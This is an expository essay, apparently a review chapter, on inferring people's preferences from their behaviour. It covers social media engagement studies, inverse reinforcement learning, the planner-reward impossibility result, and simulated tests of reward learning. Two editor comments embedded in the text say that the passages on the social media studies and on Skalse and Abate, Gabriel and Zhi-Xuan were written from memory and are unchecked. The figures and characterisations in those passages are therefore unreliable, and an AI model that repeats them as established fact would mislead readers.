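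A company that measured only reading time would choose the most tempting feed, unless users foresaw the result and stayed away. More reading can also mean that the posts have improved, and a count of posts read can't be used to tell whether they became better or just more tempting. The softmax rule would not help, since an observer who applied it would treat each impulsive choice as evidence of utility.

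### Limits that people set for themselves

If people use social media partly on impulse, they should want help restraining themselves. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tested this with about 2,000 Americans, some of whom were given an app that let them set daily time limits on their own phones. Using it was optional, and someone satisfied with her habits would have had no reason to. Those who received the app cut their use of social media and similar apps by about a sixth. The participants accepted a free and convenient way to avoid temptation, which is the kind of evidence that was missing from Caplan's argument about addiction.

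The researchers paid another group to use the apps less for a few weeks. The group's use fell by more than a third and stayed below normal after the payments stopped, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit. From a model that combines the results, Allcott and colleagues attribute nearly a third of social media use to problems of self-control. That figure depends on giving priority to what people want when they set a limit over their later wish to keep scrolling. Participants were willing to keep using the limits, which gives some support to this choice, but someone who sets a strict limit in the morning may underestimate how much she will enjoy the apps that evening.

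### Using a platform one would rather nobody used

Use can also be a poor guide to value for reasons other than self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up their TikTok accounts for four weeks. They wanted nearly $60 on average if their fellow students stayed on the platform. When asked about a plan in which the other students would leave too, TikTok users were willing to *pay* a little under $30 on average.

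The two answers are consistent. A student may dislike TikTok but dislike even more being the only one who has missed what everybody is talking about. Like someone who joins a riot out of fear, she prefers taking part to staying out while others take part. Her daily use can reveal only that preference, because she cannot choose whether her friends use the app. Even if her use were perfectly consistent, with no slips or impulses, an economist relying on it would count the platform as a benefit to her.

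The amounts are less certain than the contrast between them. Students rarely have to put a price on everyone leaving a platform, so they may not have had a settled figure in mind. They may also find a four-week break from TikTok more attractive than giving it up permanently.

### Asking people what they want to see

A platform could also ask users about their preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, surveyed several hundred Twitter users in early 2023. For each user, they collected posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected and posts she would have seen if the newest had come first. Each user then rated posts from both sets without having to rely on her memory of the feed.

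Overall, users slightly preferred the posts that the ranking had selected, so engagement had some value as a guide. But they did not prefer the political posts in the ranked feed to the ones they would otherwise have seen. About six in ten of these political posts expressed anger, compared with about half in the chronological feed, and more of them attacked the other side. People may reply to a post because it infuriates them, and a ranking based on replies will then show them more like it.

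When the researchers reordered the posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but the new order also tended to favour posts from the user's own political side. Whether that is a fault depends on whether people would want a one-sided feed if they saw it as a whole. The ratings don't show this, because users rated the posts one at a time.

Stated wishes have other weaknesses. Someone answering a researcher's survey may claim to want more serious news than she would read alone, much as a donor may give more with a fundraiser at the door. People are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment tended to underestimate their future phone use. A user who asks for long articles and then skips them may be giving in to impulse, or she may have been wrong about what she would enjoy. To find out which, a platform could show her the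 articles for a week, let her switch back at any time, and then ask which feed she wants to keep.

<!-- Editor: no source pages covered the social media studies (Kleinberg, Allcott, Bursztyn, Milli). Those passages are written from memory with rounded figures and need checking against the papers. -->

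## Mathematical limits on learning rewards from behaviour

A platform can learn something about what people want by letting them switch between two feeds, and it could run such tests for years. Some researchers have asked what an observer could infer if he eventually knew a person's complete policy and could predict what she would do in every state. He would learn nothing more by watching her longer, so if he were still unsure what she wanted, he couldn't find out from her behaviour alone.

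The question comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the search for a reward function that explains a policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. A machine doesn't need a reward function just to copy the woman in the canteen, but it does if it has to choose better than she does, or in a place where nobody has seen her choose. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application. Its designers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on Google Maps to find out how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery.

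### Many rewards for one perfect planner

Even if the observer knows that the woman plans perfectly, he can't work out her reward function, because a reward of zero for everything would make every policy optimal, including hers. Doubling all the rewards would also leave her best policy unchanged, but this matters less because it doesn't change how she ranks her options.

Other alternatives do change what she seems to want. Suppose she can eat a sandwich at her desk or join the canteen queue, which leads to a counter where she picks up a salad. At least two reward functions fit her habit of queueing.

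| Action | If she likes salad | If she likes queueing |
|---|---|---|
| Eat a sandwich at her desk | 6 | 6 |
| Join the queue | −2 | 8 |
| Take a salad at the counter | 10 | 0 |

In both columns, queueing for a salad brings a total of 8, so she queues. Suppose the counter starts closing before she reaches it. If she likes salad, queueing is worth only −2, so she will eat the sandwich. An observer who had settled on the other column would expect her to keep queueing.

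Anyone can construct such alternatives from any reward function R. Pick a number h(s) for each state s and let

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over the possible next states, and γ is the *discount factor*, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. Along any path, each h is added at one step and subtracted at the next, which leaves only −h for the starting state. The total for every policy therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. In the example, γ is 1, h is 10 at the counter and h is zero elsewhere.

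An observer who assumes the softmax rule instead of perfect planning can perfectly fit any policy that gives every action some probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the logarithm of the policy always works as a reward function. If the woman buys salad 90 per cent of the time and a burger otherwise, the observer can assign salad a reward of ln 0.9 and a burger a reward of ln 0.1. The softmax rule takes exponentials and returns 0.9 and 0.1. This still works when the model includes future lunches, because the value of reaching a state is then the logarithm of the summed exponentials, here ln(0.9 + 0.1) = 0. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the person follows the softmax rule or that the reward function is hers.

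### What economists assume to remove the ambiguity

Economists face the same problem in *dynamic discrete choice* models, which describe people who make a series of choices and consider the later consequences of each. Suppose there are 100 states with three actions in each. The policy contains 200 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state add up to one, but the reward function contains 300. According to Rawat and Rust, economists usually close the gap by assuming that

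- they know the discount factor
- people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the true probabilities
- the random shocks to utility follow a known distribution
- they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every state, such as zero for doing nothing.

The anchor supplies the missing 100 numbers. In one study of people reading serialised fiction, for instance, the researchers set the reward for giving up on the story at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this kind of assumption is risky. If the anchor is wrong, the model will still fit the behaviour perfectly, but it may predict badly when circumstances change.

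The ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* includes a proof that all the reward functions that fit a softmax policy imply the same difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. An observer who thinks the woman likes queueing will give her good advice until the counter starts closing early. If he watches her after that change, he will discover his mistake. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two environments determines the rewards up to a constant if the consequences of actions differ enough between the two.

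All of this assumes that the person pursues her rewards well. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that the players wanted to win and inferred from their serves what they believed about their chances. The researchers attributed poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs. Someone who had assumed that the players' beliefs were accurate could have explained the same serves as a desire for something besides winning.

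### One act, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who assumes nothing about how well a person pursues her rewards. They treat her behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a planner p, which includes all her biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with her policy π if p(R) = π.

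The smallest example has one state and two actions. Suppose the woman can take salad or a burger, and always takes salad.

| Planner | Reward for salad | Reward for a burger | What she takes | What a friend should bring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Salad | Salad |
| Anti-rational: takes whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Salad | A burger |
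| Indifferent: takes salad whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Salad | Either |

The same constructions work for any number of states and actions. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and follows that policy. Watching the woman in a new canteen would resolve the ambiguity about queueing, but it would not show which combination of planner and rewards produced her behaviour. In every canteen, an anti-rational planner makes the worst choice according to its rewards, which is the same choice a rational planner with the opposite rewards would make.

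Opposite rewards can explain the same act even when both planners are sensible, without the implausible assumption that a person is anti-rational. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. The cards make this unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. Her reward functions in the two explanations are exact opposites, and in both she chooses well given what she believes.

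An observer could learn more by watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, but he would have to assume that she wants the same thing in both hands and acts on what she knows. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that he could also look inside the decision process to see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner. That is possible with a computer program with clearly labelled variables, but with a human brain he would first have to work out what each signal represents.

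### How much the observer could lose

To measure the cost of this ambiguity, let V(π, R) be the total reward that policy π is expected to earn under R. The *regret* of π is the difference between the highest possible total and V(π, R). Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues a bound that holds for any policy π an observer might follow on someone's behalf:

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).

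So there is always a reward function under which his policy does at least half as badly as the worst policy could do under any reward function. The proof is short. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of every total, so for any R

Regret(π, R) + Regret(π, −R) = (highest total under R) − (lowest total under R).

The right-hand side is the most any policy could lose under R. The policy π must lose at least half of this amount under either R or −R. Choosing the R with the largest possible spread gives the bound.

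In the canteen example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the reward for the wrong lunch is at most 2 lower than for the right one. A friend who always brings salad could lose the full 2. If he chooses by tossing a coin, his expected loss is at most 1, and no other method guarantees a lower expected loss.

The bound covers the worst case, so it limits what an observer can guarantee, not what he can reasonably believe. If a friend thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the woman is anti-rational, and is sure that she likes salad if she isn't, he expects to lose at most 0.02 by bringing salad. But he can't get the 1 per cent from her choices, because they are equally likely under either explanation.

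### Why simple explanations do not help

In most problems of this kind, researchers can make progress by preferring simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something, to argue that an anti-rational planner only seems needlessly complicated.

If a pair (p, R) is compatible with the woman's policy, applying p to R produces that policy. A program that generates the pair therefore needs only a few more lines to generate the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.

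A program for the policy can also produce each pair in the table with a few more lines. For the indifferent planner, the program follows the policy and sets every reward to zero. For the rational planner, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. For the anti-rational planner, it negates both the rational planner and its rewards. These artificial pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

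Reversing the signs also gives an alternative to a realistic explanation. Suppose a psychologist has correctly described the woman's biases and tastes as (p, R). The planner −p treats any reward function as if its sign were reversed, so given −R it does exactly what p does given R. Therefore (−p, −R) predicts the same behaviour as the psychologist's account and is about equally complex.

The argument is only semi-formal at two points. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the steps above add no more than a fixed number of bits, c. They rely on intuition to judge how small c must be for a language to count as reasonable.

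This matters because, under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation. If the minus signs add ten bits, the version without them would be about 1,000 times as probable. But we still couldn't identify the woman's preferences, because the indifferent planner and the rational planner with artificial rewards don't need minus signs either, and not every language has to define a reward function for salad as the opposite of one for burgers.

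The other informal step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the artificial ones. They point out that a realistic planner would have to specify how large each bias is and, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, both within and between cultures, about what is rational, so choosing one account adds information that is not in the behaviour. These are good reasons to expect that the true explanation needs a long program, but they don't prove it.

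The main conclusion does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the true explanation were the simplest, the artificial pairs would be within c bits of it, so simplicity would give the observer little reason to reject them. The conjecture supports the stronger claim that a preference for simplicity would lead the observer to choose a wrong explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Penalising programs that run slowly doesn't help, because the indifferent planner is about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard pairs. But a pair could still meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in some states and the rational planner with artificial rewards in the rest.

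### Assumptions about people

People routinely guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* (beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour) that they can't have learned from behaviour alone.

The experiments on mistakes relied on one such assumption, that people usually move closer to what they want when they reconsider. The data could not have established this, because a revised choice is also behaviour. An anti-rational planner would revise away from what it wants, and an indifferent one would revise for no reason. The assumption is still modest, and the theorem gives no reason to reject it.

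An observer's assumptions don't have to be exactly right. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless, in the sense that the inferred rewards still lead to the right policy. Suppose the observer assumes the softmax rule with a sensitivity of β. In each state, he will estimate the value of an action a as

(1/β) ln π(a) + a constant,

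so he will give the highest value to whichever action the person takes most often. If that is also the best action for her in every state, he will find the right policy, however wrong he is about β or the shape of the noise. He could treat the woman's trembles as softmax choices and still correctly order salad, though he would misjudge how much she prefers it.

This condition is mild for random slips, but systematic influences can violate it. If the woman prefers salad but buys a burger when she eats with her colleague, and she eats with him on most days, her most frequent choice is not the one she prefers. Skalse and Abate also find that the standard models are not robust to errors about the discount factor or the consequences of actions. Suppose she eats a snack at eleven that spoils her lunch at noon. An observer who thinks she cares as much about noon as about eleven will infer that she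 likes the snack more than lunch. But if she gives half as much weight to anything an hour away, she could value lunch almost twice as much as the snack.

### Choices that reveal more than others

How much an observer can learn also depends on which choices he sees. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that he can learn more when the right answer is unclear to the person choosing.

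Their main example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one, c the loss from treating someone who isn't, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The expected loss is c(1 − q) with treatment and (1 − c)q without it, so treatment is better when q is above c. If the doctor treats patients with a 25 per cent risk but not those with a 15 per cent risk, c lies between 0.15 and 0.25. She therefore considers a missed heart attack between 3 and 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every patient's condition were obvious, she would make the same decisions whatever c was, and an observer would learn nothing about it.

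The number of decisions an observer needs to see to estimate the doctor's threshold c is proportional to 1/(dε), where ε is the error he will accept and d is the density of patients' risks near c. If borderline patients are half as common, he needs to see twice as many patients. Laidlaw and Russell extend the method to some doctors who decide badly, such as those who ignore part of the evidence but make the best use of the rest.

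Their method avoids the planner-reward problem by assuming part of the answer. They assume that the correct decision is always better than a mistake, which excludes a doctor who wants to harm her patients. The basic version also assumes that the doctor knows the true risks. If she starts treating patients at a true risk of 20 per cent because she wrongly thinks it is 40 per cent, the observer will greatly overestimate how worried she is about missed heart attacks.

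A person's errors can also be informative when she is still finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of learner. One kind, the *no-regret* learner, may start badly, but her average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. An observer can do nearly as well as she does by copying her last action. But he may never learn the rest of her ranking, because once she has settled on salad, her choices no longer give evidence of whether she prefers soup to burgers.

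The other learner follows the softmax rule, and her estimates of the rewards become more accurate over time. She never entirely stops buying soup and burgers, and how often she buys each one shows how much she likes it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover all the rewards with an average error that shrinks towards zero, if he knows her sensitivity and the sum of the rewards. Whether he can learn her full ranking therefore depends on her continuing to make mistakes, and making them in the way he assumes.

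Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only a cap on how much reward each person loses by choosing imperfectly, not a detailed model of their mistakes. They keep every reward function under which no one's loss exceeds their cap. Suppose two people with the same tastes eat in the canteen, and their rewards for salad and burgers are positive and add up to 1.

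| Diner | Chooses salad | Most reward she could be losing | If salad is better, the largest possible gap | If burgers are better, the largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 0.10 | 0.10/0.20 = 0.50 | 0.10/0.80 = 0.125 |
| Beth | 95% | 0.02 | 0.02/0.05 = 0.40 | 0.02/0.95 = 0.021 |

Together, their choices show that salad is at most 0.40 better than burgers and at most 0.021 worse. If the caps are correct, adding people can only narrow this range. Kim and colleagues prove that this method can recover the right set of rewards even if nobody chooses nearly optimally, as long as every badly wrong reward function would put at least one person over her cap.

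But setting a cap means assuming something about the planner. If salad is worth 1 and burgers nothing, Ann loses 0.20 by eating burgers a fifth of the time, so an observer who capped her loss at 0.10 has excluded the truth. If he raises the cap to 1 to be safe, he excludes nothing. Whatever the cap, he can't rule out that the two dishes are equally good, since nobody loses anything by choosing between equal options.

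### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make much stronger assumptions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. Their observer knows what an AI system is trying to maximise and that it does so perfectly. The system also correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. They prove that the observer may still be unable to predict what the system will do in a new environment.

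In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original population, 40 per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure. Half of these patients recover with A and all recover with B. The system then moves to a clinic where a second drug gives every patient that blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond, so the system's beliefs about them could be anything.

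| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries among the 40% already observed at this blood pressure | 20% of all patients | 40% of all patients |
| Total if none of the others recover | 20% | 40% |
| Total if all of the others recover | 80% | 100% |

Everything the system has done so far fits a belief that B is anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the ranges did not overlap, which is more likely when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. Watching the system in several environments also narrows the ranges. If the observer knows that something will change but not how, he can't rule out any decision.

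These limits remain after the assumptions have removed the planner-reward problem. Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption that the observer knows the goal. If the system pursues something that is merely correlated with the measured outcome, the ranges become wider. If the observer also knows nothing about the correlation, he can infer nothing from the system's behaviour about what it will do in the new environment. With the woman in the canteen, he would face both problems, because he may have misread her goals and she may have beliefs about a new canteen that he couldn't learn from her old lunches.

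### Whether preferences are the right target

Even an observer who found the right reward function would still have to decide how to use it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine could earn more reward on behalf of an imperfect planner by taking her decisions away from her. If she buys a burger by mistake one day in ten, software that orders salad every day will satisfy her preference for salad more often than she does. Unless the reward function includes her wish to choose for herself, it gives no weight to her loss of control.

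The philosopher Iason Gabriel had broader doubts about whether revealed preferences should determine what a machine does. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he notes that people sometimes want things that harm them or others. They may also have adapted their preferences to poor circumstances, asking for little because they have always gone without. More accurate inference would not solve these problems, because the preferences themselves are objectionable.

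Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences represent human values poorly because a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it and some values can't be compared on a single scale. A person choosing between a career and caring for a parent may have no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other, and in their view this doesn't make her irrational. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards.

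This proposal does not remove the need to infer preferences. An assistant that orders lunch has to work out what the woman would like to eat, and that requires assumptions about her. It also could not learn the standards just by watching people, since someone who keeps a promise may respect the rule or merely fear being caught. The standards would have to come partly from what people say and agree to, and interpreting that also requires some shared assumptions.

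The proposal reduces how much depends on the inference. A standard for such software might require it to ask before changing an order and to stop when told to, whatever it has inferred about the woman's tastes. The proposal would also make the choice of normative assumptions explicit. If her behaviour can't determine whether a burger was a mistake, the software's designers have to decide how to treat it, and under this proposal she would have a say in that decision.

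<!-- Editor: no source pages covered Skalse and Abate, Gabriel, or Zhi-Xuan and co-authors. Those passages are written from memory and need checking against the papers. -->

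## Trials of reward learning on simulated and human choosers

The designers of the lunch software will probably get some of their assumptions about the woman wrong. Computer scientists have tried to measure how much harm such errors cause by running inference algorithms on choosers whose faults they know.

In most of these trials, the chooser is a computer program. A researcher writes down a reward function, picks a bias such as short-sightedness, and computes what a chooser with that reward function and bias would do. The reward-learning algorithm receives only the behaviour, and the researcher compares the reward it infers with the one she wrote down.

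Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why it is hard to test reward learning on real people. Researchers can't choose a volunteer's biases, and they have no record of her true reward function. They could ask her what she wants, but to interpret her answers they would need a theory of how her biases affect what she says. If that theory were wrong, they could make the same mistake in both the inferred reward function and the one they check it against, and never notice. The drawback of simulation is that a simulated chooser has only the biases somebody thought to give it.

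### A doughnut shop on the way to the salad bar

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, designed an algorithm that infers people's preferences while allowing for false beliefs and for impatience that leads people to abandon their own plans. They modelled impatience with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. A higher k means more impatience. Their main example is a person who walks past a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café. The version below adds numbers to this example.

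An office worker can buy lunch in three places. Two are branches of the same doughnut chain, and the third is a salad bar. The near branch is four minutes away. The salad bar is seven minutes away in the other direction, and he passes the far branch after five minutes on the way there. On ten days he sets out towards the salad bar. On eight of them he goes into the far branch and eats a doughnut. He reaches the salad bar only on the two days when the far branch is shut.

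Suppose a man eats doughnuts eight times and salad twice, and an observer looks only at what he ate and assumes the softmax rule. The odds of a doughnut are 4 to 1, so with a sensitivity of 1, the observer infers that he values doughnuts ln 4, or about 1.4 units, more than salad. The observer treats the two salads as noise, and software based on this inference would usually order him doughnuts.

Now suppose he is impulsive. Let a salad be worth 10 to him and a doughnut 6, with k = 1 per minute, which is unrealistically impatient but keeps the arithmetic simple.

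| Where he is | Doughnut, near branch | Doughnut, far branch | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the office | 6/5 = 1.2 | 6/6 = 1.0 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| Outside the far branch | 6/10 = 0.6 | 6/1 = 6 | 10/3 = 3.3 |

He sets out for a salad because it is the best option from where he sits, but at the door of the far branch he values the doughnut more. Evans and colleagues call someone who doesn't foresee this change *naive* and someone who does *sophisticated*. A sophisticated person might take a longer route to avoid the shop. On this reading, the software should order salad, because delay no longer favours the doughnut if either lunch would reach his desk at the same time.

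His route is evidence for the impulsive reading. Someone who just wanted a doughnut would find the near branch at least as good, so under the softmax rule they would choose the far one at most half the time. The chance that they would choose it on all eight doughnut days is at most 1 in 256. But this argument fails if he doesn't know about the near branch or prefers the doughnuts at the far one.

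In a similar example with three walks, the person ended up getting doughnuts twice and going to the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café. A version that did not account for impatience inferred that he preferred doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise.

Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge the same three walks, and 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café. The reported margin was 7 points, so opinion could easily have been evenly split. What people knew about the walker made a clearer difference. The 120 people who knew he was well informed and had seen him choose the café before rated temptation as the best explanation for his ending up with a doughnut. People who knew neither of these things more often suggested that he hadn't heard of the nearer shop or liked the other one better.

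Agreement with human judges is a weak test of accuracy, since people can share a mistake, as readers of assigned essays seem to do. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority. Their algorithm also treats the value a person places on each lunch *before* discounting as that person's preference. This favors the earlier wish over the later one, as in the study of phone time limits.

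### Learning the bias from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be as misleading as assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who assumed she was impulsive might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

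The researchers tested whether a neural network could learn the bias instead. Their simulated choosers moved around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were twelve kinds of chooser: a perfect planner, five with different biases, and a noisy version of each of these six. The researchers scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

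| What the method did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumed the softmax rule | 80% |
| Started from perfect planning, then learned the bias and the rewards together | 86% |
| Learned the bias from 7,000 examples with known rewards | 90% |

Learning the bias was better on average than either fixed assumption. But when the network learned the bias and the rewards together without starting from perfect planning, the score fell to 3 per cent. We would expect this from the impossibility argument, because nothing else in the method favoured sensible planners over absurd ones.

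A neural network also plans only approximately. When the chooser was a perfect planner, an exact planning method scored 98 per cent, compared with about 87 per cent for the two learning methods. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That seems right for choosers without noise, since the exact method beat the learning methods on all of them, whatever their bias. But on a chooser whose only fault was noise, the exact method scored only 9 per cent, while the network trained on known rewards scored 91 per cent. An exact method that allowed for noise might have beaten both.

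The researchers also moved the walls of the grids and checked how well each method predicted what the chooser would do next. These are the results for the perfect planner.

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Score of the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning | 26% | 98% |
| Network that started from perfect planning | 64% | 89% |
| Network that started from nothing | 72% | 3% |

The method that predicted choices best was the worst at inferring rewards. One reason is that several moves are often equally good. A network can learn which of them the chooser tends to make, which improves its predictions but doesn't help it infer what the chooser wants.

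### When a bias helps the observer

Chan and colleagues tested how a chooser's biases affect reward inference in small simulated worlds with 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew exactly how the chooser was biased. For seven of the eight biases they tried, some strength of the bias made behaviour more informative about the reward than perfect rationality did. This comparison uses the best strength for each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse.

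The doughnut example shows how a bias can help an observer infer preferences. A perfectly patient man with the same tastes would walk straight to the salad bar every day, and an observer would learn only that he values a salad more than a doughnut. An observer who knows that k = 1 can learn more from the impulsive man. He goes into the far branch, so a doughnut must be worth more than a third of a salad. He sets out for the salad bar rather than the near branch, so a fifth of the doughnut's value must be less than an eighth of the salad's. A doughnut is therefore worth between 33 and 63 per cent of a salad to him. The uncertain cases in Laidlaw and Russell's example of the doctor were informative for a similar reason.

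Chan and colleagues found the same effect with simulated drivers joining a lane of traffic. Each driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much they rewarded speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward function they had, so the observer learned almost nothing. Those who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching them was about as informative as ruling out two of the four reward functions.

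The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the observer treated biased choosers as noisy followers of the softmax rule, he sometimes did worse than if he had ignored their behaviour and kept his initial beliefs. This also happens in the doughnut example, where an observer with no initial opinion ends up confident but wrong about which lunch the chooser prefers.

The observer may not need to know how strong the bias is. In many of the simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed softmax. If he assumes k is 0.5 in the doughnut example, he will place the doughnut's value between 50 and 67 per cent of the salad's. Whatever positive k he assumes, the upper limit is (1 + 4k)/(1 + 7k), which is below 100 per cent, so he will correctly infer that the man prefers salad.

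### How much a small error can matter

Treating an impulsive person as merely noisy is a large modelling error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a nearly correct model can also lead to badly wrong inferred rewards when actions vary continuously, as the amount of dressing on a salad does.

Suppose people who like almost no dressing are unusually likely to pour 31.70 grams. This quirk covers such a narrow range of amounts that a model without it describes their pouring almost perfectly. But if the only record is a pour of 31.70 grams, an observer who knew about the quirk would infer that the person likes almost no dressing, while one who didn't would infer that she likes a lot. Hong and colleagues show that, for any model and any set of records, there could be a chooser who differs from the model as little as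 we like, but for whom the error in the inferred reward is more than 70 per cent of the largest possible error.

To prove this, they place the quirk exactly where the records are. Real quirks would coincide with an observer's records only by bad luck, so the researchers rule such cases out with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. As the reward function varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The probability then can't rise again once it has fallen. The quirk breaks this condition because a pour of 31.70 grams is likely from people who like almost no dressing, unlikely from those who like slightly more, and likely again from those who like a lot.

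If the person and the model both satisfy the condition, then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the person's. Halving D therefore halves the limit on the squared error.

The limit is useful only if c is not too small. For a softmax choice with a sensitivity of 1 between salad and a burger, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing salad. If the observer is sure that P is between 10 and 90 per cent, c is 0.09 and the limit is about 22D. If P could be as high as 99 per cent, c is about 0.01 and the limit is about 200D. A small error in the model can therefore matter much more when the person might almost always choose the same dish.

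Hong and colleagues also tested their idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's location from how they played. The researchers could check its answer, assuming the players were trying to land on the pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, mixed it in different proportions with a near-perfect pilot, and used each mixture as the algorithm's model of the player. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the algorithm located the pad.

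This is encouraging, but the better models were partly copies of the players' behaviour. An observer who didn't know people's goals would have no such copy, and would have to learn how they fly by watching them pursue goals he already knew, then hope that they make the same mistakes when pursuing other goals.

### Foresight that changes with the traffic

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people plan indefinitely far ahead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models people as planning further ahead in some situations than in others. The study used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 driving on a simulated highway.

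Their algorithm learns one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a rough estimate of the rewards after that. The algorithm then learns how to mix the policies in each situation. The researchers tested it on road layouts and traffic scenarios they had not used in training, and counted how often its most probable action matched the participant's.

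| Method | Crossing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning distance | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| A mix of distances, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| A mix of distances that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The new method was 9.8 points more accurate than the standard one for pedestrians and 8.9 points for drivers. Some of this gain comes simply from shortening the planning distance. Letting the mix of policies vary, rather than fixing it, added 3.0 points for pedestrians and 4.3 for drivers. This comparison is better evidence that people's foresight changes with the situation. Direct imitation, which uses no reward function, predicted actions most accurately.

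The inferred rewards depended less on the assumption about foresight. The new method's rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 with the standard method's for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, which is about as well as repeated runs of a single method agreed with each other. This suggests that the rewards are fairly robust to this assumption, but both methods could be wrong in the same way. The crossing game gave points for progress and deducted them for collisions, but participants may also have wanted excitement, and the researchers had no independent record of whether they did.

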